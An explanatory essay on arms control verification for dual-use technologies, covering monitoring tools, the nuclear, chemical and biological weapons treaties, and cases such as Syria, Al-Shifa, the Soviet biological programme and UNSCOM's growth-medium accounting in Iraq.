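# Verifying limits on technologies that are cheap to develop and easy to hide

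## What verification is, and why some technologies resist it

An arms control agreement limits what states may build, keep or do, and verification checks whether they comply. The difficulty depends largely on what is being limited. Limits on long-range missiles in concrete silos are among the easiest to verify because the silos are large, stay in place and are not built for peaceful purposes. Under START I, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, each side could ask the other to open its silo roofs for a set time so that satellites could count the missiles. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), cites this as an example of a measure that makes verification easier.

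A biological weapons programme might operate in a rented building, and its main piece of equipment may be a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A satellite would show only the building's roof, and even an inspector standing next to the tank might be unable to tell it from part of a lawful vaccine line.

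Many of the technologies that worry governments most are more like fermenters, which are easy to hide and have both civilian and military uses, than like missile silos. Advanced AI may turn out to be one of them, though Daley places it between the two. A cluster of several thousand chips for training AI systems is an industrial installation that draws power and needs cooling, but the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products and military programmes.

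### Monitoring, verification and the verdict

In ordinary speech, "verification" covers three activities. Monitoring is collecting information about what a party to an agreement is doing. Verification is using that information to judge whether the party keeps the agreement. Governments then make a political judgement about whether to treat the finding as a violation and how to respond. Ifft's essay on international inspectorates, *Witness for the Prosecution*, draws the same line between monitoring and verification but counts the political judgement as part of verification.

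*Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the US Congress (Woolf 2011), breaks the process down further. The treaty's language comes first, because it defines what counts as a breach and so what monitors should look for. Monitoring systems then collect data. Analysts sort the data, discard what is unreliable and compare sources, but some ambiguity usually remains. Political leaders evaluate the resulting evidence, which Woolf calls "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". If they conclude that the other side has broken the treaty, they must choose a response, which may start with a quiet request for an explanation.

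Institutions often assign these jobs to different groups. Ifft explains that inspection teams under the American–Soviet treaties could report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation", partly to make their visits less confrontational and partly because judging a violation may require evidence that the team never saw. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), US intelligence agencies write the monitoring assessment of a new treaty and the State Department writes the verification assessment.

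A clear finding of non-compliance can also go unanswered. In 2003 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, reported North Korea's non-compliance to the United Nations Security Council and General Assembly. About two years later, Ifft noted that neither had acted. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) likewise attributes success in settling compliance disputes under the American–Russian nuclear treaties more often to politics than to technique, and above all to whether the parties still want arms control.

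It is easier to show that a state is breaking its obligations than to show that it is keeping them. Ifft advises caution before certifying compliance, because the relevant site may be one that inspectors never visited or visited at the wrong time. He adds that anyone who takes this caution to extremes will never resolve a compliance dispute.

### The tools, and what they look for

Most verification systems draw on some mixture of five tools.

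- **Declarations** are a state's own reports of what it has and where. The first report sets a baseline, and later ones record changes.
- **National technical means** are a state's own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which it uses without the other side's consent.
- **On-site inspection** puts people or instruments at the place itself: on a schedule, at short notice, or in a "challenge" inspection after another party has alleged cheating. The host can often cover equipment that has no bearing on the treaty.
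- **Material accounting** compares what entered a system with what left it and what remains, to find what is missing.
- **Human sources** are people who know about the work and talk, such as employees, defectors and agents.

Some treaties let states use their national technical means only "in accordance with international law", and the UNIDIR handbook explains that negotiators mean this phrase to rule out espionage. Governments still receive information from spies, and Ifft suggests that they could use it to point inspectors towards a suspicious site without revealing their source, though he grants that such hints carry less weight than open evidence.

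The tools work better together. A declaration gives inspectors a list to check, an inspection may contradict the declaration, and a satellite image of a building missing from the list gives someone a reason to ask about it. A cheater therefore has to get past all the sources at once and can never be certain of success. That uncertainty matters because verification should deter violations as well as detect them. It should also give honest states a way to show that they are honest.

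Monitors look for a *signature*, an observable trace of an activity, such as heat, emissions, power use, purchases or staff. A *chokepoint* is an essential input that few suppliers make. Where one exists, monitors can watch those few suppliers instead of searching the buyer's whole territory. Nuclear exporters have applied this principle since the 1970s. The IAEA's safeguards glossary describes their "trigger list" of specialised equipment and materials, whose sale to a state without nuclear weapons requires international safeguards.

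An *undeclared site* is a facility that a state should have reported to inspectors and did not. If a state has one, its declaration can be correct, because everything on it is true, but not complete. Inspectors can check correctness by going down the list. Completeness is harder to check because they must draw a conclusion about the rest of the country. Hiroshima for Peace reports that in the early 2020s the IAEA could conclude for 72 countries that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, while for another 105 it vouched only for the material they had declared.

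The IAEA judges missing nuclear material against the *significant quantity*, roughly the amount that might be enough to make one bomb. Its glossary sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235. These figures allow for unavoidable losses in processing.

*Breakout time* is the time from a decision to cheat to a usable weapon. The nearest official term is the IAEA's *conversion time*, the time it takes to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA estimates this at 7 to 10 days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal, 1 to 3 weeks from pure compounds of either, 1 to 3 months from material still inside spent reactor fuel, and 3 to 12 months from low-enriched uranium. These estimates assume that every necessary plant already exists and that the state has tested its processes, and they leave out transport and final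 assembly. Breakout could take much longer for a state that still has to build plants. The estimates determine how often inspectors need to visit, because a visit every three months gives little protection against a step that takes ten days.

### Four treaties

Much of the experience with these tools comes from four agreements.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bars states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but lets them run a civilian nuclear industry. The IAEA checks that their nuclear material stays in peaceful use. By 2024 the agency was applying safeguards in 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. This count includes the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan, all eight of which have narrower agreements.

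The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans chemical weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out its inspections. Nobody could track every chemical that might be used in weapons, so the negotiators sorted the worrying ones into three schedules with different levels of checking. The Secretary-General, introducing a United Nations expert report, called these verification arrangements the most far-reaching of any disarmament agreement.

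The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Daley wrote in August 2026 that it still lacked a standing verification regime.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. It had not entered into force when Ifft described it. Its monitoring network, planned to have 337 facilities, uses sensors for seismic waves, underwater sound, low-frequency sound and radioactivity to detect tests anywhere in the world.

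### The pessimistic argument

Debates about verification attract exaggeration. SIPRI's *Verification*, a book of 1985 from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, complained of enthusiasts who promised that satellites could read car licence plates from 200 kilometres up, and of "professional fear-mongers" who dreamt up bizarre schemes for an unbeatable cheater. The case against verifying limits on cheap, small technologies does not depend on an unbeatable cheater. Ordinary equipment and ordinary caution are enough. It has five premises:

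1. Forbidden work uses the same things as permitted work.
2. It needs little money, space or power.
3. So it will probably escape detection.
4. What escapes is enough to matter.
5. The access that would close the gap costs states more than they will pay.

Therefore limits on such technologies cannot be verified.

The UNIDIR handbook holds that complete verifiability is neither achievable nor necessary for any agreement, including one that limits missile silos. Its test is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act, which is roughly what specialists mean by adequate verification. The argument that limits on some technologies "cannot be verified" is therefore interesting only if it shows that no arrangement acceptable to states would pass this test.

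The conclusion needs all three of the claims about detection, significance and price. The claims about shared equipment and small size support the claim about detection, but someone could accept both and still think that cheats usually get caught.

Limits on some technologies are hard to verify because permitted and forbidden work use the same equipment. Ifft observes that any country with a developed pharmaceutical industry has the "capability" to make biological weapons, so having that capability reveals almost nothing about what the country is doing. Under a complete ban on a class of missile, finding a single missile proves a violation, but finding a fermenter does not, because fermenters also have permitted uses. To tell the two uses apart, an observer would need to recognise some feature that the forbidden work must have and the permitted work lacks, which might be a material, a safety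 measure or a pattern of purchases. The ease of telling them apart is called distinguishability. It is separate from integration, which is how far a technology is embedded in the civilian economy and in military organisations.

**Small size.** Budgets, floor areas, electricity use and staff numbers from actual programmes would show whether secret programmes really are small. A hidden centrifuge plant for enriching uranium is the case to examine. The figures have to cover the whole path to a usable weapon, including failures along the way, because a programme with one enormous step is not small, even if every other step is cheap. Even a small programme may be hard to hide if it needs an input that only three companies sell, because that input is hard to buy unnoticed, however little room it takes up.

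**Detection.** The best evidence against this premise would be a record of secret programmes exposed early by inspectors, satellites, customs officers or an engineer who talked. It would count even if all the buildings had looked innocent from outside. But the record would omit programmes that nobody ever found, so any detection rate calculated from it would probably be too high.

**Significance.** Some violations hardly matter. Ifft distinguishes three kinds: late paperwork and honest mistakes, breaches that become important only because politicians or the press take them up, and breaches that could alter a military balance. A refutation would require estimating the largest violation that could stay hidden and showing that it would not cause serious harm. The significant quantity gives a starting point for nuclear material, but how much cheating a state can live with is not a purely technical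 question. According to the UNIDIR handbook, the answer depends partly on whether the parties are enemies or allies, so a hidden stockpile that is tolerable under one treaty might be fatal to another.

Giving inspectors access costs states money and exposes them to their rivals. The handbook notes that watching every chemical plant in the world continuously would be extremely expensive, whereas declarations, data analysis and random inspections are much cheaper and may be effective enough. Exposure is harder to reduce. Daley stresses that access good enough to reassure a rival can also show the rival where to strike in a later war, a problem known as the transparency-security trade-off. A treaty under which states accepted deep inspection of a comparable technology would be a counterexample, as would a method that lets inspectors check compliance while revealing little else. Either would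 have to work in both directions, since a government that wants to enter its rival's laboratories will normally have to open its own.

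## Dual use: telling forbidden work from permitted work in the chemical industry

Forbidden work uses the same things as permitted work, and the pessimistic argument begins with this overlap. But almost everything armies own overlaps with civilian technology in this way. Nuclear missiles and space rockets once shared boosters and launch sites, and states have still limited missiles. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that every modern arms control agreement limits something with at least some civilian use, so shared equipment alone cannot be what defeats agreements. They argue that the prospects for an agreement depend on distinguishability, which determines how much monitoring it needs, and on integration, which determines how much that monitoring reveals.

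### Four combinations

Distinguishability in this scheme depends on four things: whether the military version looks different from the civilian one, whether factories make it differently, whether armed forces deploy it in a recognisable pattern, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship of the 1920s was easy to recognise because it had heavy guns and armour, and shipyards built it by methods they did not use for merchant ships. Slow conversion also gives monitors more time to notice.

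A technology is more integrated when it has many uses and each extra unit is cheap to produce. Inspectors counting battleships in a shipyard will also see whatever else the yard is building, while inspectors in a uranium plant learn little about a country's tanks. Combining the two dimensions gives four cases.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since about 1970. Technology puts few obstacles in the way of a treaty. | Nuclear technology. A treaty needs intrusive inspection, but states can afford to allow it. |
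| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft. States rely on their own intelligence or keep inspectors on a short lead. | Cyber weapons, and satellites since about 1970. A treaty needs inspection that states will not allow. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone" and expect arms control to fail there. They expect military AI to end up there too.

Vaynman and Volpe's most persuasive evidence comes from technologies that moved from one category to another. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space launchers used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles had gone into hardened silos, while the space launchers had grown larger and flew from well-known sites with extensive supporting infrastructure.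 The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits in the SALT negotiations. Spy satellites had also improved by then, and the Soviet Union had caught up in numbers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rockets becoming easier to tell apart. But Vaynman and Volpe cite a declassified US intelligence estimate of 1971 that separated the two kinds of rocket by their physical differences and diverging lines of development, which suggests that better satellites were not the only reason the Americans dropped their demand.

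Satellites, by contrast, became harder to classify by purpose. In the 1960s American analysts could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without any provision for verification. A decade later, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, the Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to verify this.

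### How far to trust the dataset

Vaynman and Volpe set out to cover every technology with which states have armed themselves since the industrial revolution, and checked their list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. They identified 24 technologies and divided them into 29 episodes, because some changed character over time. For each episode they wrote a case study, graded distinguishability and integration as high or low, recorded the result of any attempt at arms control, and judged how well the outcome fitted their theory.

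By their own grading, 23 episodes support the theory strongly, one supports it moderately, five are neutral and none counts against it. The dead zone contains five episodes: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only the biotechnology episode produced a treaty, which has no verification system.

The theory's perfect record deserves some suspicion, and some of the cases are graded generously. For technologies that are hard to tell apart but have few uses, the theory predicts "modest prospects", and it is hard to think of an outcome that would have counted as a miss. The nuclear treaty, with its inspectors, counts as strong support, and so does the failure of the 1964 missile talks, on the ground that states will sometimes find no workable way of monitoring.

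Motor vehicles are another case that gives the theory only weak support. They count as strong support because no agreement limits them, but the dataset records no attempt to negotiate one. In their *Online Appendix Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe explain that they left out components such as semiconductors partly because states had little reason to limit them, so including them would have overstated the support for the theory. The same reasoning could apply to motor vehicles.

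The most serious difficulty is that the two technologies that matter most here, chemical technology and modern biotechnology, receive identical grades but different classifications. Both are graded as having military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, with few uses in the armed forces and many in the civilian economy. Yet Vaynman and Volpe put chemistry in the category where inspection is possible and biotechnology in the dead zone. They expected military secrets to be the main worry in both cases, with commercial secrets a close second, and then examined the negotiations to see which had mattered more. They found that chemical firms were already heavily regulated at home, and that by the 1990s their technology was mature and widespread, so inspectors could learn few secrets that would help a competitor. Biotechnology firms had far more to lose from inspection and fought it hard.

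This account is believable, but it relies on a third variable, the value of the secrets an industry still has. Vaynman and Volpe inferred that value from the negotiations whose outcome they wanted to explain. In 1980, someone who had only their grades could not have predicted that chemistry would get an inspectorate and biology would not. The same problem would arise for any new technology with narrow military use and wide commercial use.

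### A ban on purposes

Chemistry is a fair test of the claim about shared equipment because forbidden and permitted work look almost the same from outside. The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial compound ethylene glycol are both clear, colourless, odourless liquids. Many chemical plants switch products from month to month, using the same vessels and pipes. Vaynman and Volpe quote one estimate that the industry's range had grown to well over 70,000 substances by 2000.

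Inspectors had struggled with a similar problem before. After the First World War, the Allies tried to disarm German industry by separating general-purpose machinery from machinery meant for weapons. Inspectors had some 7,000 factories to check, and many of the machines served both purposes. One firm, Rhein-Metall, made artillery while pretending to do railway work. Because the Allies left much of the machinery in place, their inspectors had to keep returning unannounced. Germany accepted these visits only because it had lost the war.

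The Chemical Weapons Convention separates forbidden work from permitted work by its purpose rather than by the machinery used. It treats any toxic chemical, or any precursor that could be used to make one, as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and domestic law enforcement. A waterworks can therefore lawfully keep chlorine to treat water, although using the same chemical in a bomb is banned. The definition also covers toxic chemicals that have not yet been invented.

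No instrument measures purpose, though, so inspectors rely partly on the clause about types and quantities. A plant that claims to make a pesticide should hold the ingredients of that pesticide, in roughly the amounts its output requires. Inspectors use the Convention's three schedules to decide where to look most closely.

Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and sulphur mustard, along with their closest precursors. These have almost no peaceful use, and a state may hold no more than one tonne of them in total, for research, medical or protective purposes. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that could go into weapons but also have smaller-scale commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which armies used in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics. Vaynman and Volpe's appendix gives chlorine as another example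 of Schedule 3, but chlorine appears on no schedule. It falls only under the general ban on toxic chemicals intended for use as weapons. Chlorine was later used as a weapon in the Syrian war.

Every year each member state declares the plants that handle scheduled chemicals above certain amounts. It must also declare plants that produce large quantities of unscheduled organic chemicals, since some of them could switch to making more dangerous chemicals. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects Schedule 2 plants according to the risk each one poses. It chooses among Schedule 3 plants and those that make unscheduled chemicals by a weighted random draw that spreads the visits across countries. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least two days' notice and the others at least five. On site, the inspectors compare the plant with its declaration and look for signs of Schedule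 1 chemicals, taking samples if necessary.

In the years before the COVID-19 pandemic, nearly 5,000 sites were liable to these visits, and the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year. At that rate, the average site would be inspected about once in twenty years, although the riskiest plants are inspected much more often. Inspections this infrequent would catch a plant in the act only by luck. They can still make forbidden work risky at a declared plant, because the managers don't know when inspectors will come and a chemist can often identify what the plant has made from a sample.

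How easily an observer can tell forbidden work from permitted work depends on how close the observer can get. A visitor walking past the pipes may be unable to tell a nerve-agent plant from a pesticide plant, but a laboratory that finds sarin in a sample can, because a commercial plant has no legitimate use for sarin. At least for Schedule 1 chemicals, forbidden and permitted work may use the same equipment but make different products. In Schedules 2 and 3 the products overlap as well, so a sample proves much less. A sample proves even less in biology, because a laboratory may lawfully study the same organism that a weapon would use.

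### The inspection nobody has asked for

Routine inspections cover only plants that states have declared. The Convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a request that it considers frivolous or abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives.

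Once on site, the inspectors have limited access. Negotiators agreed on this arrangement, called "managed access", because governments worried about military sites unrelated to chemical weapons and firms worried about trade secrets. The host must let the inspectors in, and if it locks away or covers anything, it must show in some other way that the hidden item is harmless. The host can also spend several days negotiating the terms of entry. This delay matters less for a large production line than for a few drums, which a lorry could take away in that time.

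On paper, the right to request a challenge inspection is as strong as any inspection right that so many states have granted each other. The Convention had 193 parties when they met in The Hague in November 2026, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. But no state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Convention entered into force in 1997. A request is a public accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser looks foolish or malicious, the accused seems to have been cleared, and both know that the accused may request an inspection of the accuser next.

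The threat of a challenge inspection may deter cheating even though no state has requested one in almost thirty years, but nobody can check whether it does. The threat would probably be a stronger deterrent if states had requested five.

### Stockpiles and Syria

The Convention's great success is the destruction of the chemical weapons that states declared. In July 2023 the OPCW announced that all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents from eight countries, had been destroyed. The United States finished last, destroying its final munition that month. Dual use was hardly a problem in this work, because a shell full of mustard gas has no civilian purpose and the states had told inspectors where their shells were.

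The inspection record at commercial plants is harder to interpret. As far as is publicly known, no routine inspection has ever uncovered a weapons programme at a declared plant. This could mean that declared plants have no weapons programmes, which is what the system should achieve, or that inspectors miss violations because they visit so rarely.

Syria shows what happens when a state leaves things out of its declaration. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 26 sites, and an international operation removed and destroyed the chemicals. The OPCW doubted almost from the start that the declaration was complete. From 2014 onwards it told governments that it could not confirm the declaration was complete, and its list of unresolved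 questions grew to 26. Attacks continued. The OPCW concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine, and in 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention, but none of this led inspectors to the missing weapons.

After Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let the inspectors in and opened its predecessor's files. By January 2026, the OPCW had information pointing to more than 100 sites beyond the 26 that Assad had declared, according to the United Nations meeting record *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Its teams had visited 23 locations by then, and at least two of the locations they visited in 2025 appeared to be sites that Syria should have declared.

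The Associated Press (2026) reported that in May the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several locations. Syria's representative to the OPCW said there were more than 70, along with ingredients for sarin and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals, though Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that these details are Syria's own claims. According to UN News (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the breakthrough was possible because the new government gave access to sites and documents.

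In June, Syria's government corrected the declaration it had inherited, adding a production facility, two storage facilities and the hidden munitions, as its foreign minister later recounted in Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. Syria regained its rights in the OPCW in July. In August, inspectors watched the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which were empty casings designed to carry chemical agents. They were the first chemical munitions whose destruction inspectors had verified in Syria since 2014. In early November, a team identified what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, the OPCW's new head told member states in a speech covered by Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic edition.

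In September, Defence24 counted seven of the 26 old questions as settled. The other 19 remain open and may involve substantial quantities of agents and munitions. Mines, damaged buildings and missing records are slowing the search.

Syria is often described as a failure, and it certainly was for the people the weapons killed, but it is weak evidence for the premise about shared equipment. Much of what Assad hid consisted of bombs and rockets designed for chemical agents, which could not be confused with civilian products. Inspectors noticed within a year that something was missing, but they could not reach the weapons and spent more than a decade unable to say where they were. A bigger budget for telling pesticides from nerve agents would not have helped much. The case is far more relevant to whether a state has declared everything, and to what other governments do when it obstructs inspectors,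 than to whether chemists can recognise a weapon.

### Al-Shifa

A case in Sudan shows what can go wrong when a government has to identify a plant without getting inside. On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory on the edge of Khartoum. American officials said the factory was linked to Osama bin Laden and to the production of VX, a nerve agent. Their main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the plant months before. A laboratory had found EMPTA in the sample, a chemical that can be used to make VX.

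The evidence linking the soil sample to the factory had gaps at each step. The public had only the government's word for where the sample came from and who had handled it. No second sample confirmed the result. Some chemists suggested that the test could have confused EMPTA with a trace of pesticide. Even if the identification was right, the chemical might have come from somewhere else or only passed through the factory. EMPTA belongs to a family of chemicals on Schedule 2, which a factory might have a lawful reason to handle, though nobody produced evidence that Al-Shifa had one.

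Officials had also said at first that the factory sold no medicines, but it was one of Sudan's main suppliers and by many accounts provided around half the country's drugs. A UN committee had also approved a contract for it to send veterinary medicine to Iraq. The officials' error shows how little the people who chose the target knew about what went on inside. The medicine sales alone do not clear the plant, though, because a drug factory is the kind of cover described in the pessimistic argument.

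Michael Barletta reviewed the public evidence in *The Nonproliferation Review* that autumn. He thought Al-Shifa had probably played no part in making chemical weapons, though a small amount of a precursor might once have been there. *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004) records that the American officials still defended the decision to strike the plant, but that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment.

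The strike reportedly killed one person, a night watchman. Nobody has reliably counted how many more people suffered for lack of medicines, and the published guesses differ enormously. Verification has to take account of the harm that errors can cause, because the world has thousands of legitimate plants and few that do forbidden work, so even a fairly accurate test may flag mostly legitimate ones.

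The US strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan also makes inspection look better by comparison. The Convention's inspectors come rarely, and the host may cover some of what they want to see. But they seal and split their samples and send them to more than one laboratory, and the accused can dispute the result before anyone acts on it. Al-Shifa had none of these protections. Sudan had not yet joined the Convention, so the United States could not have demanded a challenge inspection there. After the strike, Sudan asked the UN to send investigators, but Washington opposed this. Sudan joined the Convention in 1999, when the factory was already in ruins.

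## Biological weapons: the treaty without inspectors

Anthrax bacteria in a laboratory may belong to a vaccine project, whereas sarin in a commercial plant has no legitimate use. Vaccine developers need the disease-causing strain to test their vaccines, and armies need it to test masks and detectors. Both grow it in ordinary fermenters, run by staff who trained in universities and drug companies. A team that grew far more of the strain than any test required could be making a weapon with the same equipment.

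The Biological Weapons Convention therefore separates banned from permitted work by its purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did two decades later. Article I forbids members to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them. A filled bomb proves a violation, but almost everything that comes before the bomb has to be judged by intent. The exception for protective work is the hardest to apply, because a defence programme may study how an attack would work, and its laboratory notes would look to a rival like plans for one.

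### Counting something that grows

Chemical and nuclear inspectors can compare what a site holds with what it ought to hold, because their materials do not reproduce. Bacteria that double every half hour, however, multiply about a millionfold in ten hours (twenty doublings) if they have enough food. An inspector who weighed everything in a laboratory's freezers would therefore learn very little about what the laboratory could hold a few days later. A state also does not need a large stockpile if it has a few vials and a plant that can start up in a crisis.

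The Convention gives little help to a government that suspects another of a violation. The government can call for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where five states have a veto. Russia did both in 2022, when it alleged that American-supported laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons. Its request for an investigation got two votes in the Council, its own and China's, with three against and ten abstentions. There was no inspectorate to visit the laboratories and report. Since 1987, members have also exchanged voluntary reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but for most of that time fewer than half sent one.

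Detection has therefore depended on what states could find out for themselves, except in Iraq in the 1990s, where the United Nations had inspectors.

### The Soviet programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union became one of the Convention's three depositary governments. It then built the largest known biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation founded in 1974 that posed as a civilian maker of vaccines and drugs, which some of its institutes did make. The Defence Ministry ran its own laboratories, and the Agriculture Ministry worked on diseases of crops and livestock. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Several factories, including one in Kazakhstan that Alibek had directed, stood ready to begin production if war threatened.

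Western agencies suspected several military sites, including a walled compound in Sverdlovsk, and watched a test ground on an island in the Aral Sea. But satellites could not show what went on inside a pharmaceutical institute, and the agencies badly underestimated how much of the programme was in its civilian arm.

They had a very large clue in April 1979, when people in Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a leak from the compound and asked Moscow for an explanation in March 1980, but their evidence was second-hand, and some well-qualified scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet collapse, Meselson took a team to the city to investigate.

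Meselson and his colleagues published their results in *Science* in 1994. They had identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died, and worked out where the victims had been in early April. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the compound. Livestock had died farther along the same line, in villages up to about 50 kilometres away, and weather records showed that the wind had blown in that direction on 2 April. The team estimated that the escaped spores weighed between a few milligrams and a gram. Tissue that two local pathologists had hidden from the KGB showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. By 1994, Boris Yeltsin, who had run the regional Communist Party during the outbreak, had publicly blamed the military.

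Dozens of people died downwind of a suspect laboratory in a city of over a million, and an inspector could not expect plainer evidence. Settling whether the laboratory was responsible still took thirteen years and the collapse of the Soviet Union, and the outbreak revealed nothing about Biopreparat.

Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 while on a trip to France. By the usual account, the programme he described was about ten times the size British and American intelligence had suspected. Margaret Thatcher and George Bush raised it with Mikhail Gorbachev in 1990, and in January 1991 a British and American team toured four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts denied everything and kept them out of some rooms, but a technician at one institute told David Kelly, a British microbiologist on the team, that the staff were working with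 smallpox virus. By international agreement, only two laboratories in the world should have held the virus, and this institute was not one of them.

Alibek left for the United States in 1992 and described the programme's chain of command, its wartime production plans and the roles of its separate institutes. Researchers have disputed some of his more dramatic technical claims, and defectors have reasons to embellish. But Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas interviewed other former participants for *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) and confirmed the outline of his account. Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and agreed to mutual visits with Britain and the United States. These lapsed within a few years, and the main Russian military laboratories never opened to foreign inspectors.

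The Soviet case gives strong reason to doubt that intelligence agencies can verify a biological ban from outside. The Convention entered into force in 1975, but the West did not learn the general outline of the Soviet programme until late 1989. The case only partly fits the pessimistic argument that small programmes escape detection because of their size, since this one employed tens of thousands of people. It stayed hidden because the Soviet Union was a closed society and because a vaccine institute has legitimate uses for fermenters, guards and microbiologists.

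### Thirty-nine tonnes of growth medium

Iraq tried a similar cover story on inspectors who could enter its sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to verify that it did. The Council imposed terms that no state has ever accepted by treaty: UNSCOM's inspectors could go anywhere, seize documents and fly their own aircraft, and Iraq could not sell its oil freely until they were satisfied.

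Iraq first denied having a biological weapons programme, then admitted in August 1991 to some defensive research. Inspectors visited the programme's main production plant, al-Hakam, that year. It was in the desert, and its widely spaced buildings and long fence looked odd for a civilian factory. Iraq said the plant made animal feed, and later said it also made a biological pesticide. The equipment could have made either product, and for more than three years the inspectors could not prove that the plant had made anything else.

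They made progress when they stopped asking what the fermenters were for and asked what had gone into them. Bacteria multiply, but their food does not. Laboratories buy it as growth medium, a powder of nutrients, from a fairly small number of specialist companies. With tips from intelligence services and sales records from the suppliers and their governments, UNSCOM drew up an account in early 1995:

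- Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the relevant kinds of medium, most of it in 1988.
- Its hospitals, which use medium to grow samples from patients, needed less than 200 kilograms a year. The imports would have lasted them nearly two centuries.
- The medium had come in large drums. It spoils soon after opening, so hospitals buy it in small packs.
- The inspectors could find only about 22 tonnes. Some 17 tonnes had gone.

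The Iraqis replied that the Health Ministry had ordered too much by mistake, and that the missing drums had gone to provincial hospitals where rioters destroyed them after the war. UNSCOM did not believe this and reported to the Security Council in April 1995 that it could see no civilian explanation. On 1 July Iraq admitted making anthrax and botulinum toxin at al-Hakam but denied putting either into weapons.

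Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Expecting him to talk, the Iraqi government led inspectors to a chicken farm stacked with boxes of documents and admitted that it had filled more than 150 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Iraq had already admitted producing the agents when faced with a set of invoices, so Kamel's defection revealed the weapons but not the production. Even so, people who favour spies over inspectors have often credited him with the whole discovery.

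The method depended on conditions that may not exist elsewhere. Iraq had bought an essential input abroad, the sellers had kept records, and governments were willing to share them. Iraq had almost no biotechnology industry, so its civilian demand was too low for an honest mistake to explain the gap. In a country with large vaccine and enzyme manufacturers, 17 tonnes of medium could go unnoticed in ordinary consumption, and a state that made its own medium would leave no foreign invoices. Iraq had placed its orders before anyone was tracking them, so it had not disguised them. The inspectors also needed the right to demand an explanation, and sanctions to make Iraq give one.

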